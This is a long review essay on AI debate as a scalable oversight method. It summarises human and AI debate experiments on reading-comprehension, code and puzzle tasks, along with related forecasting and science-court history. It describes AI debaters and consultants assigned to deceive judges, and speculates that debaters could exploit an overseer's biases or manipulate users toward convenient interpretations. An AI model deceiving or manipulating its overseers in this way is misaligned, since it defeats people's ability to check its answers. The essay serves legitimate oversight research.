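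The verdict did not settle where the virus came from. In spring 2024 the two sides were still arguing, over a possible early strain from Shanghai and newly released drafts of the grant proposal. Decisive evidence may no longer exist. According to Alexander, the Chinese authorities killed the animals in the market without testing any raccoon dogs, the suspected carriers, and later stopped Chinese scientists from researching the question. The debate shows that two neutral, technically trained judges can reach a firm view on a complicated scientific dispute after hearing both sides. But their view cannot be checked against a known answer, as judges' views can be in the experiments where AI models debate COVID-19 claims.

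Even the firm view depended on an unusual choice of subject. Alexander gave much of the credit to the quality of the judges, and thought such judges were available only because many intelligent people were undecided on the subject. Any competent judge of a debate about whether the Earth is flat would already have an answer.

### The science court

Governments that need scientific advice face the same problem as the layperson. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a procedure for dealing with it. According to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010), he was prompted by outside interference with scientific analysis. Opposing experts would argue before a panel of scientists from other fields, who would decide only questions of fact. The panel might estimate how many cancers a certain dose of radiation would cause, for example, but would not decide how many a country should accept in return for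 electricity.

The procedure, which journalists nicknamed the science court, never had a full trial. Allan Mazur, a sociologist who had made a similar proposal, recounts its history in *The Science Court* (1993). President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force to plan an experiment, and by January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed it. Jimmy Carter replaced Ford within days, the new administration had other priorities, and the plan lapsed. The nickname had also drawn opposition from critics, who wrote about a "supreme court" of science and feared that it would declare the truth by authority. By 1993 Mazur saw even less demand for it, because established environmental groups had made technical controversies look more orderly.

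Mazur and Kantrowitz ran small versions at universities. In one, Mazur worked with two groups of scientists who disagreed about whether high-voltage power lines were a health hazard. They had testified at the same hearings for three years without discussing their differences directly. Mazur asked the scientists who warned of a hazard to list their factual claims. He sent the list to their opponents, who called it vague and untestable. After a revision, the opponents generally accepted it as a fair statement of what was in dispute. In all these exercises, the experts disagreed about much less than they had thought.

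The few remaining disagreements could not be resolved, usually because nobody had collected the necessary data. Mazur concluded that the judges had nothing useful to do, and that he would now leave them out and publish only what the experts agreed and disagreed on. Alice and Bob narrowed their dispute to an inference that the judge could check, whereas Mazur's experts were left disagreeing about something no one had measured. A judge who has to name a winner without that data can only guess or reward the better speaker. Judges never face this problem in experiments where every question has a known answer, but an overseer may often face it.

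### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagreed about the future could persuade each other if they had months to talk and were paid for succeeding. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and finally joined mixed groups and forecast again.

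The two groups ended far apart. These were their median estimates of what would happen by 2100, with a catastrophe defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |

The general figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the AI figures come from Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The institute reported that few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that neither side had materially changed the other's views.

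A smaller project in 2023 measured more closely how far participants' estimates moved. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. Over eight weeks, the median worried participant spent 31 hours on the project and the median sceptic spent 80. The sceptics' median estimate of this risk rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to events outside the discussion, saying that policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

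Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the stalemate. Some participants in the original tournament blamed its format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies to written comments, and another thought that having 59 questions left everyone with too little effort for each. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

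The participants in these projects all arrived with opinions and tried to persuade one another, so none of them was in the position of a debate judge. Wilf did not change his mind either, although the judges at his debate reached a firm view. The tournament is therefore weak evidence against debate with an uncommitted judge, but better evidence about what may happen when the overseer has already taken a side. Opponents may change their minds more when they can collect new evidence together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 per cent of scholars who had worked with their critics said their beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

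The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's short-term questions whose outcomes are now known. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on them. The more accurate participants shared no consistent view of the long-term risks, so accuracy on the short-term questions did not show whom to trust about risks that nobody can check.

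On some questions both groups were wrong in the same direction. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and specialists 8.6 per cent. A layperson who assumed that the truth lay between the two groups' forecasts would have been wrong both times.

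### Public discourse and markets

In *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, Eli Tyre summarises a conversation with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth about whether other kinds of competition reward the truth. Debate's central assumption is that honesty is a skilled debater's best strategy, and Tyre looks for everyday situations where something like it holds or fails.

Debate seems to fail in public discourse, because simple and attractive falsehoods often beat complicated truths. Tyre's example is the minimum wage. Supporters can argue in a few sentences that many people work hard for very little money, so the law should guarantee them a fair wage. Tyre considers this simple argument mistaken, though he allows that more sophisticated ones may succeed. But explaining the mistake would require teaching supply and demand from the beginning, perhaps in a short textbook. Every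 page would give an opponent something to attack, so the debater who needs the longer explanation is at a disadvantage.

One commenter replied that this is a strength of debate, because long arguments deserve more doubt. If each step has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, a three-step argument is sound 86 per cent of the time and a twenty-step one only 36 per cent of the time.

However, an argument can be short because it leaves steps out. The simple case for a minimum wage, for example, assumes that employers will keep hiring as many people as before. People rarely have to defend such an assumption in public, but an opponent in a debate can point to it in one sentence and demand a defence. Public discourse is therefore weak evidence against debate when a falsehood rests on a single assumption that the judge can understand. It is stronger evidence when exposing the flaw takes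 an argument too long for the judge to check.

Other commenters disagreed about how often that would happen. One pointed out that people arguing in public have social goals that distract them from the truth, and suggested that overseers could reject complicated proposals until the AI systems offered simpler ones. Another expected that a very capable debater could convince a person of either answer about equally easily on a question as complex as whether some AI software is safe to run.

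An efficient market seems a more encouraging analogy for debate, but it also shows how a biased judge can spoil the result. A seller who charges too much loses customers to a rival, so competition pushes the price down to what it costs to make one more item. Similarly, a debater who makes a weak argument gives the opponent an opening, so competition should push both towards the strongest arguments. Tyre then imagines buyers who always expect three times as much pleasure from a lollipop as they get. Manufacturers will make more lollipops to meet the demand, so the market will produce too many even though it is efficient and the price still matches the cost. In the same way, debaters trained against a biased judge will offer whatever that judge finds most persuasive, whether or not it is true.

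The comparison leaves out one advantage of debate, which is that a debater gains by exposing an opponent's appeal to the judge's bias if the judge finds the correction more convincing than the appeal. Neither a lollipop maker nor its rivals gain by telling customers that they will be disappointed. Tyre doubts that people would reliably be more convinced by the correction, and thinks that capable debaters would find the cases in which they aren't.

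A commenter rightly answered that bias is a problem for every way of forming beliefs, since even an ideal reasoner needs sensible starting assumptions. But in a debate the overseer also faces a system that has practised on her particular biases, which she doesn't when she reads a report alone.

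## Tests in which debaters can read a text and the judge cannot

The argument for the test bed starts from the premise that a study's judge resembles a future overseer, who cannot know the right answer but can check some of the evidence. Researchers have often created such a judge by letting two debaters read a story that the judge cannot see. The judge then answers a question about the story using only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quote. The main experiments of this kind date from 2022 to 2024. Their AI models are now several generations old, and later studies have revised some of the findings.

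### How the tests work

These experiments use questions from *QuALITY* (2021). Pang, Parrish and colleagues hired 22 writers, mostly with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to read long texts and write questions with four possible answers. Most of the texts are science fiction stories, and none is longer than about 6,000 words. To find the difficult questions, they tested each question on five people, who had 45 seconds each to search the text and answer. A question counted as hard if most of the five got it wrong but people who read the whole text agreed on the answer. About half of the 6,737 questions were hard.

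*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives as an example a question about one of the stories, in which a group of people are trapped on an alien ship run by a machine. The question asks for the ship's main concern. The correct answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the incorrect answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the incorrect answer quoted the machine's warning that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that bounty hunters would set exactly this condition. The quotation is genuine, and someone who had not read the story could easily believe the argument. The opposing writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the machine saying, "My masters merely wish to question and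 examine you."

Using fiction keeps judges from answering out of general knowledge, since they can't know the details of an invented story without reading it. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge's starting estimate was between 45 and 55 per cent in 91 per cent of debates. But the wording of a question and its possible answers can give clues to which is right. One model tested by Pang and colleagues chose correctly 43 per cent of the time from the questions and options alone, when guessing would have scored 25. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw only a question and two answers were right 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would have scored 50. The stories are also online, so Bowman had to keep judges off the internet, and an AI judge may remember a story from its training.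 The AI judges in Khan and colleagues' study scored only 48 per cent without any arguments, which suggests that they remembered little.

Quotations give the judge evidence to check. Software compares each one with the story and marks exact matches as verified, so a debater cannot invent a line of dialogue. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater defending a wrong answer could describe a different story in which it was right. Verification works unusually well for fiction, because if the narrator reports that the ship landed, then in the story it landed. A genuine quotation from a scientific paper proves only that the researchers made a claim, which may be false, so future overseers will often have less conclusive evidence than these judges had.

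Length limits stop the debaters from showing the judge the whole story. Michael and colleagues allowed each debater 750 characters a turn, of which at most 250 could be quotation, so a round could reveal up to 1.8 per cent of an average story. Khan and colleagues ended every debate after three rounds and capped the transcript at 900 words.

### The first experiments found no benefit

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to defend right and wrong answers to questions about stories. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three supporting passages. A writer earned 10 cents each time a judge accepted a right answer and 50 cents each time a judge accepted a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The 194 judges could search the story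 for 90 seconds. On some questions they had only the story, on others they also saw the passages, and on others they saw the passages and the arguments.

The judges did best when they had the passages but not the arguments. On questions where the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, they scored 68 per cent with only the story, 73 per cent with the passages and 72 per cent with the passages and the arguments. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had stopped using them after finding them misleading.

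Parrish and colleagues suspected that arguments might work better if the writers could respond to each other. In their follow-up, ten writers added rebuttals, and 16 judges who had done well in a pilot had five minutes for each decision. Judges answered 75 per cent of questions correctly without arguments, 73 per cent with opening arguments, and 72 per cent with opening arguments and rebuttals. The differences were not statistically significant. The arguments also did not help when a new scoring system encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75 per cent sure.

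Parrish and colleagues called their first experiment a case study and wrote that it was not strong evidence against using opposing arguments elsewhere.

### Debates between people

In 2023 Michael and colleagues got a different result after hiding the story completely from the judge and letting the judge take part in the debate. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, were 12 undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six members of the research team, and one master's student with experience of Jewish legal argument. Both debaters wrote opening statements at the same time, and then they and the judge took turns. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer in every round, and decided when to stop. The dishonest debater often took longer to write, so the judge received each pair of statements together, which removed one of the tells that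 had worried Irving and Askell.

Each judge tried to achieve the highest possible average score. The score for a single debate was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Every halving of p costs one point. A judge who ends at 50–50 therefore scores −1 before the penalty for extra rounds, and one who is 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer scores about −6.6. Over many debates, judges do best by reporting the probabilities they really believe.

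The penalty makes a judge consider what another round is worth. Suppose she is 80 per cent confident and her confidence is justified, meaning that she is right in 80 per cent of such cases. Her expected score before the penalty is

0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2) ≈ −0.72

If the judge were justifiably 90 per cent confident, her expected score would be about −0.47. If she expects two more rounds to take her from 80 to 90 per cent, she gains about 0.25 and loses 0.10 to the penalty, so she should continue. The penalty also helps to keep the story hidden. A judge who starts at 50–50 can gain at most one point, so more than 20 extra rounds would lose her more than she could gain, even if they made her certain. In 20 rounds the debaters could quote little more than a third of an average story.

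Michael and colleagues recorded 413 sessions. People judged all of them, but the debaters and consultants were sometimes people and sometimes GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model:

| Condition | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

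With human debaters, judges were right 10 percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies. Some of the questions had faulty or arguable answers, and Michael and colleagues estimated that this limited any judge's accuracy to about 92.5 per cent. The best two judges made no mistakes in their combined 36 human debates.

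The scores are less encouraging than the accuracy. A judge who answered 50–50 and stopped immediately would have scored −1, and only the judges of human debates beat that on average. Extra rounds explain part of the low scores, and overconfident mistakes probably explain much of the rest. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95 per cent confident were right only 88 per cent of the time. Bowman, who worked on the study, said that after several months of practice judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6 or 7 per cent of questions. He saw no easy way to make the method much more reliable.

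Debate did no better than consultancy when GPT-4 took the place of the human debaters and consultants. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much per round as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates had already appeared. It was also worse at deceiving judges. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time, but when GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right more often if it defended the wrong answer (87 per cent) than if it defended the right one (74 per cent). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could be sure of the answer once they caught the model in a clumsy lie, whereas an honest consultant could never remove all doubt. An opponent adds little when the judge can already see through the liar, so this result reflects the weakness of 2023 models more than the value of debate. Within months, Khan and colleagues found that debate did better than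 consultancy with a later version of GPT-4.

Michael and colleagues also read every human debate and consultancy in which the judge was wrong. In 52 per cent of those consultancies, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can provide that evidence, but in 46 per cent of the wrongly judged debates the honest debater had left out important evidence. In 38 per cent the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in a third the judge had stopped too soon, either after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could reply to the new reasoning. (Some debates had more than one problem.) Requiring an extra round would be an easy remedy for stopping too soon. Better debaters would leave out less evidence, but the dishonest ones would also lie better, and Michael and colleagues say that further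 experiments are needed to show which effect is larger.

The conditions were not perfectly controlled. Debates began in February 2023, but the researchers developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 in July. Some participants left and others joined in the meantime. Those who stayed had practised debate for months and were new to consultancy, which may have made debate look better, but they had also become more experienced judges by the time the consultancies began, which may have had the opposite effect. The six participants from the research team also knew what the experiment was meant to test. Participants learned the correct answer after every session and met regularly to discuss their mistakes, so the judges had more help than an overseer could expect on questions without an answer key.

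### Debates between AI models

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo. To make the debaters more persuasive, they had the model write 16 versions of each argument. A second model, which had not seen the story, picked the version most likely to convince the judge. Both people and AI models served as judges. The 21 human judges had passed a test phase, and after their initial training nobody told them whether their answers were right.

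| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

A useful way to read these figures is to ask how much of the gap between ignorance and reading the story a debate closes:

share closed = (debate − no arguments) ÷ (reading the story − no arguments)

Debate closed about 60 per cent of the gap for AI judges. The share is less certain for human judges, because Khan and colleagues did not test any who could read the story. They instead used the 89 per cent accuracy of Pang and colleagues' readers, but expected the true figure to be higher because they had kept only questions that every earlier reader with enough time had answered correctly. Debate closed 97 per cent of the gap if the true figure is 89 per cent, and 70 per cent if it is 100 per cent. Either way, people who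 had never seen the story got most of the benefit of reading it from a transcript of at most 900 words.

The human judges were also more cautious than those at New York University and tended to be underconfident. Khan and colleagues found that the judges were at least 75 per cent confident on 65 per cent of the questions, and right on 94 per cent of those. When people misjudged a debate, the most common problem was again that the honest side had made a weak case, usually because it had chosen poor quotations.

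Khan and colleagues also held a tournament among 20 AI debaters of varying strength and gave them ratings like those of chess players. Stronger debaters were better at defending both right and wrong answers, but the advantage was larger for right ones. When copies of the same model debated each other, judges were more accurate with the stronger models. With a consultant instead of a debate, judges did worse as the consultant became more persuasive. These results fit the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for questions about short stories.

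There are two reasons to be cautious about that result. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, because companies had trained them to be helpful and honest. They reduced the problem by choosing more plausible wrong answers and rewriting the instructions, but a model without this tendency might have gained more from practice at lying. The comparison with consultancy also depended on a gullible AI judge, which believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time, according to Julian Michael in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. A 2024 follow-up study led by Samuel Arnesen trained a better-calibrated judge along with the debaters, and still found that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate.

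### Whether the arguments or the quotations helped

Debate did not help Parrish and colleagues' judges, but it helped later judges a lot. Michael and colleagues offered several explanations. Their debates could always continue for another round, so a dishonest debater had to expect a reply. Their judges could question the debaters and could not skim the story themselves. Because they made all these changes at once, their experiment could not show which one mattered. Khan and colleagues' experiment helps narrow down the explanations. Their human judges did equally well whether they questioned the debaters or read a finished transcript, and every debate had a fixed length. AI judges did best after one or two rounds. Hiding the story completely is therefore the most likely explanation, since a judge who can search a story for a few minutes may find much of what the debaters would show her. Differences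 between the debaters may also have played a part.

The quotations may have helped the judges more than the arguments did. Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The judge was less accurate with arguments alone than with arguments and quotations, because the dishonest side could lie more easily. It was much more accurate with quotations alone than with both. The debaters' explanations of the quotations had helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. Khan and colleagues kept the explanations in their main experiment because people find such debates more natural to read. Parrish and colleagues' judges had also done best with passages and no arguments.

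An opponent was still useful, because each side could reveal what the other had left out, like the rival parties in Milgrom and Roberts's model. A judge can usually understand a line from a short story once she sees it, so these experiments mainly test whether opponents will reveal the evidence. They are much weaker tests of whether arguing helps a judge interpret it. Carro and colleagues report a similar objection from 2024, that verified quotations and privileged access to the text limit how fully experiments can test the advantages theory predicts for debate.

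In the story about the alien ship, a single line from the machine almost settles the question. If most questions were like this, the judge would hardly need a debate and could rely on anyone willing to quote the right line. Pang and colleagues asked their readers how much of the text each question required, and for 19 per cent of the hard questions the readers said a sentence or two. Michael and colleagues left these questions out. But the readers' agreement with each other was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so some questions that one line could settle probably remained.

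Later evidence suggests that a few passages are often enough to answer the questions. *L-Eval* (2023), a test of how well models handle long texts, reused 202 of the questions and reported that readers could answer most of the dataset's questions by extracting paragraphs. Pang and colleagues had concluded the opposite. They used software to pick the 300 words or so that most resembled the correct answer, and their best model still scored 15 points below people who had read everything. But the software matched sentences by their wording, and a debater who understands the story can choose better ones. The human debates support this, since judges were right 84 per cent of the time after seeing only 3.5 per cent of the story, or fewer than 200 words.

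Michael and colleagues see it as promising that the judge needs to read so little, because an overseer could never read everything an AI system has read. They also acknowledge that some knowledge may not fit into a few quotations. An experienced specialist may recognise a pattern from thousands of cases without being able to point to any passage that proves it. Khan and colleagues make a similar point about facts that a model learned in training and cannot trace to a source. An overseer may have much less to check when judging such claims.

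Bowman raised the opposite problem. The debaters quote from the story in every turn, so in a long enough debate the judge could read the whole story and ignore the arguments. In the experiments, judges stopped long before they had seen much of the text. When Khan and colleagues extended their debates to six rounds, which left room for more evidence, the AI judges did not become more accurate. The results therefore do not come from judges reading the story bit by bit. But the design does not suit debates that need hundreds of exchanges, as a dispute over a long proof might. This was one reason Bowman's group wrote a set of graduate-level science questions, on which judges would need the debaters' expertise as well as their documents.

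### Two answers, one of them right

The experimenters keep only two of the four answers to each question, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. The judge knows that exactly one is right, so she can find it by rejecting the other. Judges in Michael and colleagues' study usually decided against a debater they caught in an obvious lie, which was sensible because one of the two debaters had to be defending the right answer. An overseer could not assume that either answer is right. If two AI systems propose different treatments for a disease and one turns out to have invented its evidence, the other treatment may still be useless. Julian Michael says in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that researchers have barely explored how a choice between two wrong answers could improve a model during training.

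Judges had to choose the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, even if the story was ambiguous or the writer had made a mistake. Michael and colleagues therefore explained to participants how the dataset had been made. Judges could use this to guess what a writer had meant, so some of their success may come from skill at reading exam questions. In 13 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the question was at fault. When someone asks an AI system a real question, there is no examiner whose intentions they can guess. Michael and colleagues note that the meaning of an ambiguous question would then depend on the user's own situation and goals, and that debaters might manipulate the user into accepting a convenient interpretation.

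### Whether consultancy is too weak a rival

Zhang and colleagues, summarising these experiments in 2026, specify that debate beats consultancy when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. That condition matters a lot in the New York University results. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40 per cent of the time, so judges were right 60 per cent of the time with them. Overall accuracy with consultants was 74 per cent, and about half of the consultants were honest, so judges must have been right about 88 per cent of the time with an honest one, slightly better than the 84 per cent they achieved in debates.

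If an adviser defends the right answer in a share h of cases, and judges behave as they did in the experiment, their accuracy will be

0.88h + 0.60(1 − h)

This reaches 84 per cent when h is about 0.86, so an adviser who was honest more than six times in seven would have served these judges better than a debate. The judges might have done even better in practice, because they would have doubted the adviser less if they knew it was usually right, but they would also have been easier to fool when it was dishonest. The 60 per cent figure is more relevant for a system that may be deceiving its overseer on purpose.

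The length of the session also matters. Khan and colleagues found that consultancy became more accurate as they added rounds, up to the maximum of six, while debate did not. Their main comparison, at three rounds, therefore favored debate more than a longer one would have. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges could continue for as long as they liked, and consultancy still did worse than debate.

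Arnesen's follow-up compared debate with stronger alternatives, including "double consultancy", in which the judge sees a case for each answer but the two advisers do not respond to each other. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people use AI advice when judging answers, this was the strongest alternative to debate in the follow-up. Part of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy may therefore come from the judge hearing both sides, whether or not they reply to each other.

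Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy, where the model chooses its own answer, with open debate, where an opponent argues against that choice. Judges accepted the model's choice less often when there was an opponent, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that training on the verdicts would be less likely to reinforce wrong answers. A more sceptical judge can also reject right answers, so the value of an opponent depends on how often the model is wrong. The study also compared judges who saw a debate with judges who answered unaided. Debate helped on only some tasks, and Julian Michael notes that it brought no improvement on those without a hidden text.

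## When the judge lacks ability rather than access

A debater can help a judge who has not read a story by quoting the right line, but quoting Lemma 23.8 does not help the reader of the long proof, who has already read the lemma and could not follow it.

This difference gives a reason to doubt the second premise in the argument for the test bed, that an access gap can stand in for an ability gap. The obvious way to test the premise is to choose a judge who is worse at the task than the debaters and show the judge everything the debaters can see.

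### With and without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues staged debates with both kinds of gap. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets and reduced the options to two, one right and one wrong. For three of the sets, only the debaters could read a relevant text: a QuALITY story, a Wikipedia article, or an expert's explanation of the answer to a difficult science question. Five sets had no such text. They contained school and university exam questions, questions that invite a popular misconception, logic puzzles, school maths problems, and the same science questions without the explanations. The ninth set used images, which the judge could also see.

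Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, argued every side and also served as one of the four judges. Debate did better than ordinary consultancy whether or not there was a hidden text. How it compared with the direct-answer baseline depended on the text and on the judge:

| Judge | Effect of debate with a hidden text | Effect of debate with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | no improvement | less accurate |
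| GPT-3.5 | more accurate | more accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | more accurate | no clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | more accurate | less accurate |

On the questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no clear difference either (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues consider the two judges of intermediate ability the most informative. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no ability gap. Of the two intermediate judges, one gained from debate and the other's gain could have been chance. The first judge's p-value of 0.037 means that a difference at least this large would turn up about 4 times in 100 if debate had no effect. With four judges to compare, one such result is weak evidence.

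Even on tasks that hide a text from the judge, every judge did better when given the text than when hearing a debate about it, so the results fell short of Kenton and colleagues' own standard for strong evidence.

They also read 12 debates about logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In these puzzles, the judge gets some invented rules and a fact, such as that Fae is a cat, and must decide whether a conclusion follows, such as that Fae is not herbivorous. In 11 of the 12 debates, the judge had made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often pointed out the exact flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge had failed to use that point. When people misjudged debates about stories, the usual problem was that the honest side had left out evidence or quoted badly. A better debater can fix that, but it is much less clear how a debater can help a judge who hears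 the right objection and doesn't follow it.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training also put debate at a disadvantage. Companies tune their models mainly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate is a less familiar task, and some practice at it might help. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding tended to make them less accurate. Perhaps the weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored the better reasoning in the transcript.

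When the model chose which answer to defend, an opponent made judges more sceptical, which helped them catch the model's mistakes but also led them to reject more of its correct answers. With nothing hidden from the judges, the model chose correctly on 84 per cent of questions, and the weaker judges were less accurate overall with an opponent than when they heard only the model. Developers might accept that in training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only wastes a good example.

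### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that would predict when debate helps a judge who can see everything. In their format, one copy of a model proposes a solution and argues for it. A second copy, the critic, reads the solution and agrees or disagrees. A weaker model then labels the solution correct or incorrect. They compare this with open consultancy, which is the same procedure without the critic.

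The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle solution if it exactly matched the right grid.

Plain accuracy would have been a misleading score. The strongest model on the programming problems solved 74 per cent of them, so a judge that accepted everything it wrote would be right 74 per cent of the time without checking anything. Elasky and colleagues used a measure called macro-F1. For the label "correct", precision is the share of solutions with that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of deserving solutions that get it. Then

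F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages this figure with the same figure for the label "incorrect". The judge that accepts everything scores zero on "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only about 42 out of 100.

| Task | Debaters (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
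| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The two small changes could easily be due to chance. In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before.

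The judge gained when the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could by looking at the solution alone. In the two pairings without a gain, critic and judge were about equally good at this. The size of the ability gap does not explain the pattern. In the first two rows the debaters solve about 9 per cent more of the problems than the judge does, yet one judge gained 14 points and the other almost nothing.

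The judge also had to check what the critic said. If a critic says the program fails on a particular input, the judge can work through the program with that input. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts and found that judges in the successful pairings had nearly always done some checking of their own. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one, where it mostly summarised what each side had said. Because neither condition was met in the same two pairings, the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough without the other. Elasky and colleagues treat the explanation as a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairings.

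A better judge gains less from a critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the first row with the debaters' own model, the score without a critic rose from 69 to 81, while the score with one stayed at about 83. The gain from adding a critic therefore fell from 14 points to 3. Part of the original 14-point gain came from instructions that had made the judge too suspicious of lone proposers. With simpler instructions, the original judge gained 7 points, the figure they consider more reliable.

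In the successful pairings, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Judges who also read the rebuttals reached the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant effect when they cut their debates from three rounds to one. These results fit poorly with the theory of debate, in which the debaters narrow their disagreement over several rounds until the judge can settle it. The experiments show that a single good objection can help a weak judge, but they hardly test this narrowing process, which is supposed to make debate work on problems far beyond the judge's ability.

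The critics in these experiments were also free to agree. After hearing the critic, judges in the successful pairings scored within 3 points of it, so they had in effect adopted its judgement. That works well when the critic is trying to be right, but a critic rewarded for winning might produce objections that are just as convincing and less often true.

### When the answer key is wrong

Reliable answer keys are also harder to get for harder tasks. In an earlier experiment with a popular set of programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that debate raised the rate at which judges accepted programs that failed the tests from 30 per cent, when judges saw only the program, to 90 per cent. The cause was faulty tests. One task asked for a series of dates from a start date to an end date, both inclusive. There are ten dates from 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote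 programs that returned ten, the judge accepted them, and the judge's correct decision was scored as an error. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

Competition maths had a different problem. In one pilot debate, the proposer gave the right final number but assumed a key step without proving it, and the critic did not challenge it. Graded against an answer key that contains only final numbers, this debate would count as a success, but it would fail the reader of the long proof, who wants to know whether the argument holds.

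### People who cannot program

The judges in both studies were AI models with some skill at the task. In 2024 the group at New York University tried to create a much wider gap in ability by asking people who had never programmed to judge debates about code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots with five judges, all of whom had worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments. The judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the program would produce. They could question the models and search the web.

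| Pilot | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Easier programs, GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 right | 10 of 10 right |
| Harder programs, Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 right | 9 of 10 right |

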